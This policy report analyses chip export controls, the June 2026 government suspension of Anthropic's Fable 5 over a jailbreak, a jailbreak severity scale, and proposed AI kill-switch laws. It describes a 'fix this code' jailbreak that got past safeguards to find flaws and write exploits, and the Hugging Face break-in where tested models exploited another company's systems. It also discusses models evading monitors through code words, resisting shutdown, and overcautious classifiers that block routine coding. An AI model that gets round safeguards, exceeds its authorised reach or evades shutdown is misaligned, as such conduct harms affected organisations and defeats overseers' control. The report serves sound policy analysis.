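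The US Chip Security Act would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* says it would require the Commerce Department to establish security mechanisms for advanced chips exported from the United States. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* reported that the House had included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

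The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the requirements in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Foster the company could implement them. Foster's account is the only evidence of this, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

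The act may not require continuous tracking. The committee's March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. It allows up to a year before exported chips must comply. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that predictable inspections give smugglers a chance to move chips around, and that random visits would work better.

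Tracking can show officials that a chip has left the country where it should be, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. Officials can then ask for the chip's return or, if it needed a licence, withhold the next key. Tracking doesn't show what the chip is doing, so the act would change very little for someone misusing a model on a legally bought chip that hasn't moved.

### Old chips and small models

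Replacing today's chips with locked ones would take years. Cloud companies commonly plan to use a server for about six years, and designing a new chip takes perhaps two or three. If designers began adding locks in 2027, the first locked chips might go on sale around 2030, and the last unlocked ones would stay in service until the mid-2030s. A firmware update could add locks to some existing chips much sooner, but owners who intended to misuse a model wouldn't install it.

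Unlocked chips would become a small share of the total before then. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip had a lock, the old ones would supply only a tenth of that power by the end of the period. This would help a lot with controlling the training of new frontier models, which takes enormous numbers of chips. It would help less against misuse, because the old chips would still exist and an attacker needs very few of them to run a finished model.

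How few depends mostly on memory. A model's weights take up roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's weights are numbers called parameters, and people often compress each one to half a byte with a modest loss of quality. At that size, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with 70 billion takes up about 35 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. A model with a trillion takes up about 500 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. Running a model takes some extra working memory, but all of these models still need very little hardware compared with a data centre.

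Proposals for chip controls concentrate on hardware more powerful than ordinary personal computers. CNAS would apply licences primarily to specialised data-centre chips. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, applied to high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. There is good reason to leave personal computers out, since a lock on every one would intrude on a vast number of people who have done nothing wrong. Barnett and colleagues also hope to exempt consumer machines, unless sufficiently dangerous models have already spread or better algorithms let such models run on very little hardware. They rate the readiness of methods for controlling these machines as low.

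For now, the most capable open-weight models are too large for most home computers, so hardware controls could still limit the scale of an attack. Someone with a desktop could run one agent on a smaller model, but running thousands of strong agents at once would require many data-centre chips, which licensing and tracking proposals cover.

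## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic responded with a hard stop, switching both off for every customer worldwide. Fable 5 stayed offline for about eighteen days.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic set its classifiers to block many cyber requests that were probably harmless. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

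On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order barring every foreign national from using either model, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

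The order was formally an export control and covered only foreign nationals. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it could not cut off foreign nationals alone.

The Commerce Department appears to have used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Four members of Congress, two from each party, said this was their understanding in a letter to the department on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Ten days before the order, Trump had set up testing of advanced models before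 release, but the scheme was voluntary and explicitly avoided licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report. Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and she says Anthropic isn't paying her (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison 2026).

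She described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model software with flaws, some already public and some planted for the test. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

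Anthropic accepts that it had set the safeguards to block this behaviour, out of caution, and the researchers got the model to do it anyway. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass because defenders need models to do exactly this work, which goes a little too far. How much harmful help the researchers obtained matters more than whether it counts as a bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

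These comparisons are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little to what an attacker could already do. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because known and planted flaws may be an easy test. Weaker models found those flaws too, but that doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found with the same technique in harder code, where its underlying model outperforms the others. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it has a strong interest in that conclusion, and its published account includes no test on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find.

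The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. When Fable 5 returned, the company published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block, which includes exploit development as a high-risk use. Security professionals and criminals both write exploits every day, and Anthropic wants to block such requests until it can better tell the two apart. Yet it described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. One demonstration that a small model can reproduce gives an attacker almost no extra help, but the classifiers should probably have blocked it under Anthropic's own list.

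### The dispute between Anthropic and the government

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that senior officials called the controls a last resort after they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident", and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

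Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that recalling every model over a finding like this one would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

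The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials described hours of talks early on Friday, while a source familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks covered the jailbreak but not how important the government thought it was. The members of Congress asked the Commerce Department when it had first raised the matter, whether it had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether it had shown Anthropic the evidence and let it respond.

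Anthropic could hardly have built a proper fix in 90 minutes, since it took about two weeks to train and test a new classifier. But it could have taken Fable 5 down for a few days, or sent security-related coding requests to an older model while it investigated. Anthropic wanted to keep the model online unless someone showed that the bypass was serious, while officials wanted it offline until that had been ruled out. Either position is defensible when the facts are unclear, but the government's would be more convincing if it had explained what it feared.

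Officials may have known more than they disclosed. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it could not establish why. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. Even if the suspicion was correct, it would mainly show that the technique had spread. The group would have gained little from Fable 5 if it used the technique only for work that Kimi K2.7 could also do.

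Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. It had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the suspension. But Kahn relays an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer may have inflamed tensions, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on frontier models may sometimes be justified, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind this one, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

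### Whether anyone can block every jailbreak

Most of the outside experts who commented thought the government had asked for something no developer could deliver. Moussouris wrote that the behaviour described in the report "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any attempt to fix it would make the model worse at repairing software. She compared the order with a 2013 international agreement that restricted trade in "intrusion software". The agreement was worded so broadly that it also covered people who report flaws and respond to break-ins, and she helped negotiate exemptions for them over several years.

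About 100 security professionals from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Adobe signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. Moussouris said her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is much stronger evidence of what practitioners think of these models and of export controls than it is about the bypass.

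CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains why some jailbreaks will always remain. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. More and better examples make these judgments more accurate, but no finite set covers every possible wording. Attackers also have better tools for finding the gaps. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method that improves an attack using only the target service's responses.

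The institute had also broken through some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the model that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by agents within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's method worked only on a limited range of requests. The institute's jailbreak still sounds at least as serious as Amazon's finding. A rule that any jailbreak justifies a stop would therefore have kept Fable 5 and every competing model off the market from the start.

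A government could still be justified in acting on some jailbreaks. CNAS wants a graded response that includes cutting off public access as one option. Both CNAS and Anthropic object to a trigger that almost any jailbreak would satisfy.

### What the outage cost

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the harm the outage caused, whether in money, lost work or attacks that defenders failed to prevent. The available evidence consists of complaints and predictions. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, but Nolan's account mentions no specific harm. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI creates "a massive imbalance at the worst possible time", since attackers don't follow the rules that bind defenders.

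Most customers probably lost little. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it yet. Anthropic's other models all kept working, so a company that had built something on Fable 5 could move back to Opus 4.8, with some trouble and worse results. The same order would have been far more disruptive a year after release, once hospitals and banks had built the model into their systems.

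The open letter's two main arguments are in some tension. If other models find flaws about as well as Fable 5, attackers would have gained little from the bypass, but defenders also lost little when the model went offline. The letter is more convincing about Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Its users were vetted organisations doing defensive work, and nobody had accused them of misusing it. They lost access because it shared an underlying model with Fable 5. Selected American companies and federal agencies regained access after two weeks, while other partners, including those abroad, waited longer.

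The outage also damaged trust in American suppliers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Several European politicians used the episode to argue for models under their own control. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models. That would be a serious problem, since officials rely heavily on companies to report their own test results, but there is no clear evidence that it has happened.

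### How the models came back

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the first group, more than 100 organisations, on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The members of Congress had asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and who would decide, but Lutnick did not address either question in that remark.

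Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it issued the order.

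The new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. This partly bears out Moussouris's warning. The company could block the reported technique, which she had doubted it could do, but defenders now face more interruptions to ordinary work. Passing flagged requests to an older model reduces the disruption, because a programmer still gets an answer. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and someone who approaches the model differently may succeed more often. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is broader evidence about the safeguards after the model's return.

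Anthropic also made commitments to the government. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to share reports on misuse before publishing them.

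Earlier testing alone might not have prevented the June dispute. Government testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had been notified of the launch date several times and had not objected. The promise to share information about jailbreaks seems more useful, because the dispute began when Amazon told officials about one and they had no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

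### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's answer to that problem is the shared scale it has been drafting with other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
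|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools already do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

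The first and third axes concern different skills. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with AI models the attacker needs. If G, B, W and D are the four scores in the table's order, the rule is

provisional level = CJS-0 if G = 0; otherwise, the level assigned to the total G + B + W + D

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools therefore gets the lowest rating, even if it is broad, easy and well known. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack, which is rated CJS-4.

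Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that an enormous number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw, made public in December 2021, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and no other tool could have, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero and the scoring stops, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

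The example also shows a weakness in adding up the scores. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, yet in 2021 that one vulnerability threatened a large part of the internet. To address this, Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum, which assessors can raise if, for instance, a jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, combines dangerously with another jailbreak, or exploits something the developer can't soon repair.

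Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from two decades of rating ordinary software flaws. CVSS, the best-known rating system, gives a flaw a base score from 0 to 10. Log4Shell still has the 10 it received in 2021, because an unpatched server is as exposed as ever. The CJS scale instead measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak's rating could drop to zero if a rival released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though the public would then be in more danger.

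### Scoring the June bypass

In Anthropic's comparisons, weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the one exploit. If those comparisons are right, the capability gain from the June bypass was zero. That would make it a CJS-0, and an assessor would not need to look at the other three axes.

But suppose an official gave the bypass the smallest score above zero for capability gain, perhaps because Fable 5 worked faster or more reliably than the weaker models. The other axes would then count. Breadth would be above zero because the technique worked on more than one flaw. Ease of weaponisation might fall in the middle, since the request was simple but the researchers still had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability would have been low while only Amazon and a few others knew the method, and close to the maximum by 15 June, when Moussouris's account was public. A disagreement over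 a single point of capability gain could therefore move the bypass from the bottom of the scale to well above it, and the dispute in June was largely about that point.

Moussouris's strongest argument might count against the model. She said the behaviour was too fundamental to repair, and under Anthropic's draft, the lack of a near-term repair is a reason to raise a jailbreak's level. It is unclear whether an assessor could still use that reason if the scoring had already ended because the gain was zero.

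Assessors would also have to decide how to test for a gain. They could rerun a report's examples on other models, as Anthropic did, or try the technique on harder targets to see how far it goes. The second approach takes longer but gives much better evidence of what a determined attacker could get. The choice matters more if the developer is also the assessor because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain, companies are tempted to play down jailbreaks in their own products. A published scale at least lets outsiders see which score they disagree with.

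CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack, try variations on it and test it on models from across the industry. CNAS's four axes overlap with Anthropic's, but one of them, depth, covers whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work, which the CJS scale doesn't measure directly. That seems useful, since a jailbreak that keeps working over hours of independent work could help with many more steps of an attack than one that yields a single answer.

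The CJS scale doesn't specify when a developer should withdraw a model, and Anthropic hasn't said which level, if any, would justify taking one offline for everyone. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

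## Laws that would require or order a shutdown

When the US government wanted Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had no law designed for that, so it used export controls. Legislators in several places have tried to create such laws. Some proposals would require developers to build a way to shut their models down, and others would let an official order a shutdown.

### The Seoul commitments and SB 1047

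At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This differs from promising to switch off a model already in use, although some news reports called it a kill switch. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

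California came close to imposing a legal duty later that year. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training began, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to describe in advance when it would shut a model down, and to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown, though the state's attorney general could have gone to court.

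Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a test based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and so give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act because it also has a $100 million threshold.

### What current law requires

California's 2025 law on frontier AI relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar rules but a 72-hour deadline for reports. Neither law requires developers to have an off switch or lets officials order its use. No equivalent federal law existed in July 2026, when Roll Call's *AI companies would need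 ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that Congress had not agreed on a framework for AI.

The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The EU has moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. These rules are of little use against a criminal who misuses a general-purpose model, because they apply according to a system's intended use.

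A separate part of the act does cover that case. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the act's examples include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act before anyone is hurt. However, the act sets no timetable for an emergency, and the Commission may well begin by discussing the problem with the company.

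### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI prompted its models to attempt complex attacks as a test of their hacking abilities. According to Roll Call, the agent that attacked Hugging Face combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with a model it had not yet released. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* adds that the models exploited a series of software flaws, including one previously unknown, while looking for material to help them pass the test.

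Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) also cites the Fable 5 suspension and presents the bill as a remedy for models that go rogue or have "insufficient guardrails". The House appears not to have voted on it by December 2026. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

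The text before the US House of Representatives covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent, that would pay for about 23,000 chips for three months. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. Probably only a handful of companies meet these conditions.

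The cost threshold will cover fewer models as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power and still stay below it. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it can't cover a new model such as Fable 5, which was three days old when the government acted, because a new model earned nothing the year before. The drafters presumably meant a company's revenue from all its covered models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could make this explicit when it revises the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

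A covered company would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

CISA would also have to consider requiring a graded response, with steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The 2023 report *Deployment corrections* proposed similar measures. CISA could decide against the requirement, so the Office of Ted Lieu slightly overstates the bill's effect when it says the bill would "establish" such a framework.

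### The emergency order

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify the company's compliance through an audit or inspection, and the secretary would report to Congress.

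A company that disagreed with the order would have 48 hours to petition the secretary who gave it, but the petition would not suspend the order. If the secretary didn't decide within five days, the petition would fail automatically, so this first review could take a week. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken one could last until the secretary or a court ended it.

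The act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for violations of its general duties and up to $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, but a company with $50 billion would lose only about 15% of its daily revenue. The secretary would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. If one of the largest developers refused to obey during an emergency, it might be more useful for the Attorney General to ask a court to intervene, which the bill also allows.

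### Whether misuse would trigger an order

The secretary's power depends on the definition of a covered incident. The US House of Representatives text lists four kinds, all of which must occur outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct by the system that is "unintended by a developer or operator" and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
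- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Suppose a customer jailbreaks a hosted model and uses it to carry out a cyberattack that does $150 million in damage. The customer intended the attack, but the developer didn't. The bill doesn't define "operator", but it mentions operators and users separately, so an ordinary customer is probably just a user. Even if a customer who runs an agent is its operator, the phrase "a developer or operator" suggests that it is enough for one of them not to have intended the conduct. On either reading, the attack would qualify under the second trigger.

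It is harder to say whether a model caused harm when it only gave advice. If a person follows a model's instructions and releases a pathogen months later, the company could argue that the person caused the deaths. That argument is much weaker when an AI agent carries out the attack itself.

The missing definition of "operator" matters even more for the loss-of-control trigger, which requires no damage. If a criminal customer counts as the operator, an agent that steals data on the customer's orders is pursuing a goal its operator intended, so the trigger probably doesn't apply. If the customer is only a user, neither the developer nor the operator intended the theft, and the agent could qualify as out of control even though it followed the customer's orders. The drafters probably didn't intend this reading, but a secretary who wanted to act early could rely on it.

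Some jailbreaks might also count as concealment. A model that answers a customer in code words to get past an output classifier is arguably hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism. One successful jailbreak could then be enough for a shutdown order, although a proportionate response would presumably be to suspend the customer's account.

Apart from these strained readings, an order against misuse could come only after serious harm. If police found a customer with a working plan for a nerve agent from a model, nobody would have died yet, and the second trigger wouldn't apply. The same would be true if someone published a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The bill mentions "credible risk" when it describes the graded response, but only as a factor for CISA to consider in deciding what companies must be able to do. An emergency order still requires an incident to have happened.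 Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the bill lets the government act on a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but the text is narrower than that.

It isn't clear that the bill would have covered either of the incidents its sponsors cite. Nobody has linked the June bypass of Fable 5 to any deaths or to $100 million in damage. The Hugging Face attack looks like loss of control, but it began in one of OpenAI's tests, and the bill excludes incidents during testing. The government could argue that the test ended once the models reached another company's computers. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment.

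### Open-weight models under the bill

A developer that only publishes a model's weights would probably fall outside the bill, because it doesn't run a service and may earn little directly from the model. If it also sells access to the model, the bill could cover that service but not the downloaded copies. The bill could also cover a cloud provider that hosts another company's open-weight model, if the provider earned enough from hosting it. The bill exempts organisations that run or offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

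CISA would have to consider how developers release their weights when it revised the definitions, so it could try to include more open-weight developers. But it could hardly require them to stop copies they can't find. TJ Marlin, the chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, which has developed an AI security product, supports the bill in principle but told Computer Weekly that it "controls providers, not crime", since criminals can use open or foreign models. He is right about determined attackers, but the attackers in the best-documented cases so far used commercial services such as Claude, which an order could have shut down.

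### The British amendment

A British proposal for a shutdown power came before the American one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked on it with ControlAI, a campaign group that later supported the AI Kill Switch Act. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as a last-resort power to shut down data centres in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors, including two Conservatives. The Commons voted on three amendments when it debated the bill on 16 June 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel's doesn't seem to have been one of them.

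Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. The text is in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of amendments from August. The amendment would let ministers make regulations giving a Secretary of State the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks would include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

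This trigger suits cyber misuse much better than the American one does. The compromise can happen "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so the trigger applies whether the model acted by itself or a person directed it. The minister could also act before a catastrophe happened. If criminals used a jailbroken model to get into a power company's control systems, the minister could step in before they cut off the electricity.

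Even so, the trigger is narrower than Clement-Jones's description of the power. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he wanted a "vital safety net" to stop a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, but his amendment applies only once a network has been compromised. The trigger also fits biological misuse poorly, because someone who uses a chatbot to plan the release of a pathogen doesn't need to break into a network. A jailbreak might count as a compromise of the AI service, but only if the bill covers that service. Baroness Kidron proposed a separate amendment to find out whether one of the bill's main definitions includes chatbots.

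The British text covers preparation and restarting in more detail than the American bill. Data-centre operators and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's instructions and hold regular emergency exercises. Before resuming after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

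The provisions on appeal are less satisfactory. The High Court could cancel the government's measures and order compensation, which the American bill doesn't mention. But the amendment gives a right of appeal to companies facing enforcement action, such as the closure of their premises, over a suspected offence, and doesn't clearly extend it to the original shutdown order. A company could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review of that order. This part of the revised text also refers to the wrong subsections, apparently because someone added a paragraph to Sobel's version without updating the references.

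### How the measures compare

| Measure and status | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary, 2024) | Risk above a threshold the company sets | The company | Signatories' frontier models | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | Conditions the developer sets out in advance | The developer, or a court if the attorney general sued | Models costing over $100 million to train, while the developer controls them | Ordinary court appeal |
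| California and New York laws (enacted) | No shutdown; safety incidents require a report | – | Frontier models and their developers | – |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Commission judges action necessary, for example because of a systemic risk | European Commission | General-purpose models offered in the EU | EU courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Hosted models costing over $100 million, from companies earning at least $500 million | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
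| British amendment (opposed by the government) | Reasonable belief that AI has helped compromise a network, with catastrophic risk | A British Secretary of State | Data centres and widely used AI systems | High Court, at least for enforcement measures |

The EU measure covers misuse most clearly, because the Commission can act on a risk in any field before harm occurs, but it is much less suited to an attack that unfolds over a few hours. The American bill is better designed for speed, but its trigger is usually met too late for misuse. Letting officials issue the bill's order on credible evidence of serious misuse would solve that problem, but would also make them more likely to make mistakes.

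The British amendment is the only one that would explicitly let officials turn systems off themselves. The others rely on the company to do it, which is quicker if the company cooperates. If it refuses, or if attackers have taken control of its systems, officials may need direct access to the machines.

### Why the British government refused

The government rejected the proposed power in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still use it, or develop similar ones, elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

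This argument is strong when the attacker is abroad. A criminal in another country could keep using a model against a British hospital after Britain had cut off its own users, and the hospital might lose a tool it needed to defend itself. The argument is weaker when the harmful system runs in a British data centre, since closing the centre would at least interrupt the attack. A national order can also have effects beyond its legal reach, as it did in June when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide.

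Britain probably couldn't rely on the same result. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. A foreign company might respond to a British order by leaving the British market and still serving everyone else.

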